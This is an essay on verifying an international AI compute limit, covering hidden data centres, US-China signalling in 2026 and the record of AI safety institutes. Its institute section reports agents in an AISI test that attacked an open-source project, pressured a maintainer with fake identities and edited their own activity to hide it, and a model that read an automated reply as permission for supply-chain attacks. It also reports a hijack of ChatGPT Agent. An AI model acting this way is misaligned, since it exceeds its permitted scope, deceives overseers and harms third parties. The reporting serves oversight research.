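All the trials in the table assume that inspectors know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as the forbidden amount of compute gets smaller. They cite a program that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment much like a hospital's or a hotel's.

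Chip records have gaps too. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has located the data centres that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for very large sites. It has traced 15.7 million chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million might remain unaccounted for after further tracing. They conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult to hide. Intelligence agencies may know more than the public.

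Whether this would ruin an agreement depends on its compute limit. Ten thousand H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations, MIRI's limit, in about 28 hours at full speed. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁷, which would take the same site more than three years. Satellites are therefore nearly useless for enforcing MIRI's limit but useful for enforcing the higher one, at least until better algorithms reduce the compute that dangerous systems need. Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips instead. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, a hidden site could use only chips that already existed, and those would matter less as they aged.

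### Results that should change minds

A sceptic should hardly react to another successful laboratory prototype, since people rarely publish prototypes that fail. A level 3 trial could move her much further. An independent team, ideally one that sceptics had helped to choose, would try to hide training in a data centre with thousands of chips and real customers. The inspectors would not know when, or whether, the team was cheating. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that inspectors could catch a forbidden run at a known data centre. Suppose she also thinks they would have a 70% chance of passing the trial if they could, and a 10% chance if they couldn't. A success would then raise her estimate to 44%. If the inspectors found all of twenty hidden runs, she could conclude with 95% confidence that they catch at least 86% of runs like those. The trial should also show that the inspectors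 learned nothing about the company's models and data, because McBride and Thierer's objection is mostly about access.

Even so, she would learn little from this about hidden sites. To test whether such sites can be detected, a government could secretly set up a cluster of 1,000 chips and challenge another country's analysts to find it.

Supporters should expect early versions to fail, so one broken prototype should barely worry them. It would be much worse if attackers could still defeat the system after its designers had repaired it several times, especially if the failures triggered no alarm. A supporter who is 80% confident that verification is feasible might give this outcome a 15% chance if she is right and a 60% chance if she is wrong, in which case seeing it should lower her confidence to 50%. She should be at least as troubled if journalists discovered a data centre with 20,000 chips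 that had run for a year without any government noticing, because better sensors at declared sites would not have detected it.

Lucid promised to publish the results of its 18-month project whatever they were. If the project ends without any published results, she should treat that as mild evidence that the attacks went badly.

### Whether a working method would be enough

Some people think the technology is already adequate. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked on site, questioned employees and examined equipment could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. Scher and Thiergart partly agree. They think physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, but they say most of the approaches they studied need years of research first. The less mature the technology, the more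 access a government has to give foreigners, so better methods would at least make an agreement politically easier to accept.

Governments may still not agree to limit AI even if compliance can be verified. Cankaya and colleagues, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, report no clear consensus on how much a tested and ready system would change leaders' decisions. It would address the argument that one country can't slow down because its rivals wouldn't. They note that the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, made this argument when an interviewer asked him about pausing dangerous AI development. But governments may also be racing because they want what AI offers, and verification won't change that. Similarly, seismologists could monitor a full nuclear test ban decades before governments agreed on the text of one.

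A successful trial should change estimates of whether states could detect cheating much more than estimates of whether they will sign. It could still affect how quickly they act if they decide to. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), which draws lessons for AI from nuclear treaties, recommends building an incomplete system that governments could finish quickly once they had the political will. The case for funding trials now is that many of the methods take years to develop, and a crisis might leave only months to use them.

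## Reading the conduct of rival states

Before two governments let inspectors into each other's data centres, each has to decide whether the other would keep an agreement, based only on the other's words and conduct. Most of what the American and Chinese governments told each other about AI in 2026 was friendly, but that is weak evidence that either would keep an agreement, because a government that planned to race in secret would have been friendly too.

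### When words are worth something

Cheap talk is a statement that costs the speaker the same whether or not it is sincere. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from it. One party knows a fact, another has to respond to it, and the message is free. In their best-known example, the fact is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants a response that matches the number, while the speaker wants one that is higher by an amount *b*. The speaker therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and the listener knows it. The number of different messages that the listener can believe is at most the largest whole number *N* for which:

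2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

If *b* is 0.01, the speaker can credibly distinguish seven levels, which is enough for a useful report. If *b* is 0.1, the speaker can distinguish only two, roughly "low" and "high". Once *b* reaches 0.25, the listener should ignore the message.

Rivals can learn from each other's statements when they want nearly the same response. Suppose criminals steal a powerful model from a Chinese company and the Chinese government warns Washington. Both governments want the thieves stopped, so the Americans can mostly believe the warning. An American assurance that a break-in by runaway agents was an accident is much weaker evidence, because the White House would say the same after a deliberate attack. A promise to observe a compute cap is weaker still, because each government would like the other to stop whether or not it intends to stop itself. If a sincere government would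 make that promise 95% of the time and an insincere one 90% of the time, the promise favors sincerity by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06.

### Acts that are expensive to fake

A costly signal is an act that would leave a state worse off if it did not mean what the act implies. The political scientist James Fearon described two kinds in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A leader ties her hands by creating a penalty she will suffer only if she breaks her word, usually the anger of voters who heard her give it. She sinks costs by spending something she can't get back whatever she does next, as when she mobilises troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands raises the risk of war. Fearon admitted that real leaders sometimes bluff, which his model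 doesn't explain.

Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) added instalment costs and reducible costs. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 CSET report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, applied all four mechanisms to AI. The last two examples in the table are adapted from that report.

| Mechanism | When the state pays | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A president announces a ceiling on training and signs a law that makes any breach public |
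| Sinking costs | Now, whatever it does later | A government pays to dismantle a half-built data centre |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | A government commits itself to ten years of accounting for every AI chip in its data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover some of the money by acting as it promised | A government funds models whose workings people can understand, which pays off mainly if it deploys AI cautiously |

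Imbrie and colleagues also looked at companies. They treated Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until after ChatGPT came out as a costly signal of restraint, because Anthropic gave up the chance to be first.

An expensive action by a rival state is evidence of restraint only if a state that meant to race would have been less likely to take it. A government that spends billions on testing its own models, for example, may want safer models, or it may want more reliable weapons.

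### From Beijing to Washington

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides were discussing guardrails for AI and would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups away from the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Bessent also said that the Chinese were interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. If he is right, China's interest is weak evidence of its sincerity, since a country that is behind gains from any rule that slows the leader.

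The American government had a selfish reason to talk as well. Former US officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) argue that safety talks give Washington a view of China's advances and vulnerabilities. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI, according to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). That view is consistent with supporting talks, since a government can want to stay ahead of a rival and still want to talk to it.

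The talks began in September, alongside trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called them candid and constructive, which are standard diplomatic terms. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) points out that Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, also discussed an emergency mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of serious AI incidents.

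Xi then visited Washington for three days, and both governments published statements on 26 September. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), they announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue in November, and the Chinese statement added that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. The Straits Times reports that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese foreign ministry wrote "AI", and claimed that the leaders had agreed on the American term. Otherwise the two accounts of the AI agreement match, so each government has publicly accepted the same two commitments, a low standard that the later promises don't meet.

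By mid-November the channel was not yet working, and officials were still contacting each other directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Governments can easily announce a hotline, but answering it at a tense moment is harder. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

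### Ten days in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November about the coming summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not offer to slow anything down, and said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. Exchanging tests could become evidence of good faith, because a government that shares its best test for dangerous biological knowledge may reveal what its own models can do, while a bluffing government would share manuals that anyone could download.

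Over the next few days the United States did two things that China disliked. It signed a declaration with nine partners, including Japan, India and Singapore, on protecting AI supply chains and stopping the theft and smuggling of AI technology. VOA reports that Mao Ning, a Chinese spokeswoman, objected to closed and exclusive groupings. On 16 November the Commerce Department released a rule on renting chips.

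Earlier controls mostly covered chip sales, so Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries' data centres. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced American chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will give a company based in China, or in about twenty other restricted countries, access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. The rule applies worldwide and counts linked sites together, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil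 and Singapore, which had signed the supply-chain declaration only days before.

The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that officials will judge applications under the rule case by case, so the rule isn't a ban. It isn't a safety cap either, because it places no limit on American companies, and 750 H100s at full speed would finish a training run at the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty in about 15 days.

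The rule is strong evidence that the United States meant to compete, but it is little evidence of whether the American offers of cooperation were sincere. It did come three days before the summit and take effect on the day of the meeting. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, and Bessent, who runs the Treasury, was also the public face of the AI dialogue. But he had said all along that the United States would both compete and talk, and a government that hoped for a joint limit might also tighten controls beforehand to have something to trade. Amodei, for one, wants the frontier companies to slow down and the controls to stay.

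Domestic politics make the rule even harder to interpret. Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia on 12 November over an affair with a businesswoman whom American officials suspected of spying for China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions widespread attention to the diversion of chips to China and predictions of intense scrutiny by Congress. The administration may have wanted to look tough that week for reasons unrelated to the summit. On 23 November, Nvidia reinstated Huang after Trump and his officials worked behind the scenes to bring him back, according to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026). A Chinese analyst would have struggled to infer a single American intention from that fortnight.

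### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The phrase doesn't appear in the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In that account, Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The White House had not published its own account by the following day, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

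Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no content, date or method. On the same day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese account names no limits on military systems. Xi had already agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new understanding or which operations it covers.

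The claim that both countries intend to adopt guardrails therefore comes from the American side, and the Chinese side has published something vaguer. Trump may still have described a real agreement, since leaders often agree in private on things that their officials leave out of a short statement. He had spent months rejecting guardrails, so his change of tone is slightly more informative than if he had always favoured them. But he was also facing criticism over a series of technology outages at home, which gave him another reason to sound careful.

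Xi's conduct can also be read in more than one way. He met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. This was two days after the announcement of a rule aimed mainly at Chinese companies. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks China badly needs to stop further export controls and sees Trump as its best hope. That would explain the welcome even if Xi had no interest in limiting AI.

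The clearest development since then came on 3 December, when US officials met six companies that had signed the White House's voluntary accord. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they meet these dates, Chinese officials will have some evidence that Washington can get its companies to do something inconvenient.

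Enikos' *G20* (2026) reports that Trump also plans a private meeting with Xi at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. A joint text on guardrails would mean more than another pair of separate statements, especially if it defined an incident and said who would answer the channel. Its absence would be only mildly disappointing, since the summit comes less than four weeks after Shenzhen, leaving little time to prepare a new agreement.

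### China's offer to everyone else

China has made its largest AI proposals to the world rather than to the United States. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for international cooperation on risk and a bigger voice for developing countries. It also called on developers to keep AI always under human control, and Xi said almost exactly the same thing in Shenzhen three years later. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters.

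An insincere government would give up little by making these proposals. They win support from countries that fear exclusion, and they contrast well with American export controls. They also set no limit on Chinese development. The 2023 initiative opposes obstructing other countries' AI, and in August 2025 China's cabinet set a target of more than 70% uptake for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. That target concerns the use of AI, not the training of frontier models, so it is compatible with a cap on training. But China has not offered to slow its own development, and its domestic plans amount to rejecting any general slowdown.

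A sincere China might behave the same way. If Chinese leaders believe they are behind, they may think a freeze would lock in the American lead and refuse one now that they would accept once they had caught up.

### How much each act shows

The table gives a likelihood ratio for each act as evidence that the government concerned would restrict its own frontier developers under a verified limit if its rival did too. These ratios are rough judgements.

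| Act | What it cost | What a bluffing state would have done | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: both agree to hold AI talks | Officials' time | The same, to learn about its rival | About 1 |
| September: both announce an incident channel | Almost nothing until someone has to use it | The same, then been slow to set it up | 1 to 1.1 |
| 10 November: US offers to exchange testing practice | Nothing yet | Made the offer and shared little | About 1 |
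| 16 November: US chip rule | Lost business and a quarrel before a summit | The same, to protect its lead | 0.8 to 1 |
| 19 November: Xi receives Trump warmly and calls for human control of AI | Some pride | The same, to prevent more chip controls | About 1 |
| 20 November: Trump promises joint guardrails | Some embarrassment if nothing follows | Probably the same | 1 to 1.1 |
| 2023 to 2026: China proposes global governance but no slowdown | Very little | The same | 0.9 to 1 |
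| 3 December: US sets dates for company auditors | Money and effort, mostly the companies' | Perhaps the same, to reassure voters | 1 to 1.2 |

None of these acts should change anyone's estimate much. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the United States would hold back its developers in this way. If she counted five friendly American gestures as independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, her estimate would rise to about 29%. But the gestures all came from one administration with one set of motives, and if she treats them as a single observation, her estimate rises to only about 22%.

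The same reader can be much more confident that both governments want to avoid an unintended war, because their interests overlap there and they described the incident channel in matching terms. McBride and Thierer's doubts about illiberal states apply mainly to promises that would reduce those states' power, so a working hotline wouldn't refute them.

### Acts that would show more

- *Reporting an embarrassing incident.* A Chinese official calls Washington to say that agents from a Chinese laboratory have escaped, before anyone outside China has noticed. The report would reveal a weakness and invite blame. A bluffing government would keep quiet, or report only what was about to leak.
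- *Admitting inspectors.* Either government lets the other's technicians examine a data centre. A bluffing government would offer a model facility, so the visit would be worth far more if the visitors chose the site from a list.
- *Delaying a national project.* A government postpones a large training run that it wants and could afford. A state that meant to race would find this very expensive, unless the project was late anyway.
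- *Binding its own companies by law.* A statute with penalties is harder to drop than an accord in which companies "aim" to do things.
- *Keeping the channel open during a quarrel.* China cut off several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. If the AI dialogue survived a dispute of that size, both sides would have shown that they valued it for its own sake.

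Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that China would use the incident channel honestly. If China did use it honestly, he would expect it to report a given embarrassing incident 50% of the time, since even honest bureaucracies hesitate. If it didn't, he would expect a report 5% of the time. One such report would raise his estimate to 81%. If American intelligence discovered an incident that China had not reported, his estimate would fall to about 18%. He would still know much less about whether China would accept a cap, because admitting an accident is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

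### How signals mislead

A signal works only if the other side reads it correctly. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, which he attributed to China building its own. Someone hoping for restraint could read the low orders as a sign that China was cutting back. The sender can reduce such mistakes by saying in advance what an act will mean, for instance by announcing that a data centre will stand idle until talks end. Such an announcement is cheap talk, but it is useful for explaining an act that is already expensive.

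Outsiders also can't see most of what a state gives up. If China postponed a big training run, American analysts would ask whether it had run out of chips. The export controls therefore make Chinese restraint harder to recognise, whether or not they slow Chinese AI. American sacrifices are no easier to judge from Beijing. The chip rule hurt some exporters, but in the week of the Huang scandal it may have helped the president politically, in which case it was hardly a sacrifice.

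Leaders also change. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but Trump has two years left in office. A new Congress arrives in January 2027, and an analyst in The Straits Times says Democrats have signalled that they will press for stricter chip controls. American chip policy has already proved short-lived, since the November rule also repealed a Biden-era rule from January 2025 that nobody had enforced. Chinese leadership is more stable, but Xi's priorities can still shift. Commitments that need a legislature or a court to undo them are therefore better evidence of a country's future conduct than friendly gestures between leaders.

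The hardest problem is that a state can consider its own act defensive while its rival sees it as hostile. The Commerce Department presents the chip rule as a way to stop companies getting around existing controls, while China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Each can cite the other's reaction as proof that it was right to be suspicious. The controls would also complicate any future inspection. A verified limit would require China to declare its advanced chips, including any smuggled ones, to a rival that punishes smuggling. Even if China fully intended to respect the limit, it would have a reason to hide the smuggled ones, and inspectors who found them would probably conclude that it was cheating. An amnesty for chips declared by a certain date would remove that reason and make it harder for China to explain any chips it left out.

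## Judging the record of AI safety institutes and scientific panels

Even if inspectors could detect violations of an AI agreement, they would need an organisation to work for, and none exists for frontier AI. People who wonder whether such an organisation would be competent and honest therefore look at AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI systems and advise on their risks. Britain and the United States each announced one in November 2023.

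AI safety institutes are only loosely comparable to the agency in MIRI's draft treaty. An institute tests a company's model because the company agrees, whereas the agency would not need the company's permission. Companies also set some of the terms of testing, and a nuclear inspector could not work on such terms. For example, before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI said it would work with relevant government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" to test the model, and would recommend security controls to outside testers.

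The American institute mostly tests American companies' models under American law. Britain has few frontier developers, so its institute, AISI, also mostly tests American models. AISI has shown that officials from one country can examine an ally's models if the companies consent, but nobody has shown the same between rivals. AISI reported that in July 2026 the two institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so the institutes didn't need China's permission, and the exercise provides no evidence about how China would treat an inspector.

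Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that an international body would be both competent and safe from abuse. She sees a 95% chance that at least one national institute does good technical work if such a body would meet that standard, and a 75% chance even if it would not, because testing at home with everyone's consent is much easier. Good work by at least one institute should then raise her estimate only to about 35%. If every institute had failed, her estimate should have fallen to about 8%.

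Five tests cover most of what she would want to know about an institute:

1. **Access.** Does it get models before release, with their safeguards off?
2. **Accuracy.** Do its measurements hold up, and does it admit mistakes?
3. **Speed.** Do its results arrive before the decision they concern?
4. **Independence.** Could it publish something that a minister or a company would hate?
5. **Effect.** Did anybody do something that they would not have done anyway?

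Effect is the hardest to observe, since a company that quietly fixes a fault leaves no public trace.

### Three British evaluations from 2026

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute had begun testing models before release by February 2024 and had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024. Much of its work uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an AI agent has to break into. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on one of them in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It was the second model to complete the attack.

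On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The institute had been testing seven models on two cyber ranges, in a total of 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten runs. These were nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

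In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one maintainer into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

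AISI accepts much of the blame. Nobody had built live monitoring for the runs, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. However, some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions. According to OpenAI, the prompt also named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds. The activity started on 25 July, so it went on for up to three days before anyone noticed. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

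The institute has since tightened its network controls, started adding live monitoring and begun auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. It also plans an outside review by METR, and Anthropic intends to assess the Mythos 5 transcripts itself. AISI deserves credit for publishing the report, but it gave up less by doing so than it might seem, because GitHub, which hosted the project, and the people the agents had contacted already held some of the evidence. The incident also shows that a future agency running every developer's most dangerous models with their filters off could cause the accidents it was set up to prevent.

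**GPT-6 Astra in September.** AISI used what it had learned from such incidents to test GPT-6 Astra before release, this time in a simulation. The model completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the test to listed local systems, the model still occasionally attacked simulated targets that were not on the list.

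The comparison between models is more reliable than the 29.2% figure, because a model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave differently outside one. Even the comparison could mislead if Astra is better than its predecessors at spotting simulations.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. AISI had done its work in time to inform the release, but it did not publish its full account until 28 September. OpenAI released the model with its standard safeguards, which are designed to block such attacks. Around the time AISI published its account, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, but it based that decision on its own tests.

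AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

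Twelve successes out of twelve would normally imply a true success rate of at least 78%. But a configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, and because every run had this mistake, repeating the test can't correct for it. Nobody was defending the network, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The institute disclosed all of this. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute will correct the starting position and also test models from outside the network.

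The wrong prediction matters more for a treaty than the faulty router does, because an agency that set capability thresholds would have to forecast when models would cross them. A well-funded team of specialists has just made a badly wrong forecast about its own test.

The NCSC responded by advising organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated and to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The British prime minister had seen the findings before he said it was time to draw a clear line to keep AI under human control, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. He may have planned to say so anyway. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on the market for about two weeks when AISI published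 on 1 December. OpenAI says that AISI tested an earlier version and that the public model has stricter safeguards.

### The American institute's changing names and purpose

The US AI Safety Institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In November and December 2024, it and its British counterpart published joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release. In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan to give the institute a new name that kept the word "safety" and to leave its duties largely the same. That June, the government instead renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

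In 2025 the US Department of Commerce also changed the mandate, telling CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the instruction about foreign regulation almost word for word. The 2026 change was therefore mostly cosmetic, but the 2025 mandate committed a testing body to one side of the argument over international rules.

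CAISI's technical work continued through much of this. In 2025 its experts found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents this as one of several cases where government testing improved the company's security. OpenAI had a reason to praise a voluntary arrangement, but its account of the flaws is specific and embarrassing enough to believe. This is some of the best evidence that an institute's findings changed a company's product.

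By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to match its new instructions.

Leadership at the US center for AI safety was already unstable. In April the government hired a director and fired them within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* notes that the Commerce Department gave no reason. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two of the president's advisers. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A month later,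 two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people outside government think this could bring the center more prominence and money, while critics fear that the White House will alter or mute its findings.

The Associated Press also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress began asking why. The claim that it stopped publishing is slightly too broad, since NIST has issued guidance on incident readiness under the center's name. Such guidance is no substitute for test results on named models, though NIST does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. If an institute published its findings on rivals' models and withheld those on its own country's, foreign governments would have good reason to discount everything it said.

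The American body is also short of money. ABC News puts its annual budget at $10 million. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put it at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for AISI. The United States therefore spends about a ninth to a sixth as much as Britain on testing models, although, by Lee and Hedlin's count, American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

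Independence from industry is harder to measure. Christiano used to work for the American body and still advises it, while also sitting on the committee that governs safety across OpenAI. He favours a slowdown, so it would be hard to accuse him of protecting the company's release schedule. But few people understand AI systems well enough to test them, and most of those who do have worked for a developer or might want to. An international agency would have to hire from the same small group.

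These grades are rough judgements on the public record.

| Test | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Good, by consent | Good, by consent |
| Accuracy | Good at measuring, poor at one important forecast, open about errors | Good in the ChatGPT Agent case, otherwise hard to check |
| Speed | Tests before release but often publishes afterwards | Tests before release |
| Independence | Fairly good, though it relies on the companies it tests | Weak, and weaker since April 2026 |
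| Effect | Public warnings and changes to its own methods | Security improvements to a product |

### The network, Europe and China

In November 2024 the American government hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name too, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its largest published exercise on AI agents, from July 2025, Singapore led tests in nine languages for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests of hacking. The participants cared more about how to run such tests than about how the models scored. The network met again around February 2026 and in Seoul that July, and both times AISI reported on best practice and open questions.

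This is useful groundwork for shared testing standards, because countries that measure the same ability differently can't agree on a threshold for it. It is poor evidence about a verified limit, because the members are mostly American allies who were comparing methods and had nothing to lose by doing badly.

The European Union's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, is a better example of an authority with real powers. It oversaw a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to these models to evaluate them, and to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Most of the leading developers are American, so the Commission's use of these powers will be the closest thing yet to a test of compulsory inspection across borders. After only a few months, it is too early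 to judge the results.

China has no single equivalent of an AI safety institute. Lee and Hedlin describe responsibilities divided among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and other bodies. The regulator recently required safety testing and protection against loss of control, and officials have visited laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. But some agencies lack technical skill, while many of the best specialists work at private research institutes that can't demand access to a company's models. Britain has nearly the opposite problem, because its institute has the skill but depends on companies' consent. Divided responsibility also makes joint work harder. If Washington and Beijing exchange testing methods, as American officials proposed in November, it isn't obvious who in Beijing should receive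 them.

### What scientific panels can add

A panel reviews evidence instead of testing models. The best-known example is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. AISI coordinated the interim version of May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The United Nations General Assembly created a separate scientific panel in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and its annual report is meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

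Panels do well on independence because no single government or company controls the text, but they are weaker on access and speed. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By the following May, AISI said that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. An annual report that relied on the December estimate would have been out of date for more than half the time before its next edition.

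A panel could still help with a treaty, mainly by settling what both sides accept as fact. It could take up Finke's idea of surveying American and Chinese experts about the conditions for relaxing a limit. If experts from both countries signed a specific statement about which test results should count as dangerous, that would be more informative than another general chapter on risk.

### Competent but dependent

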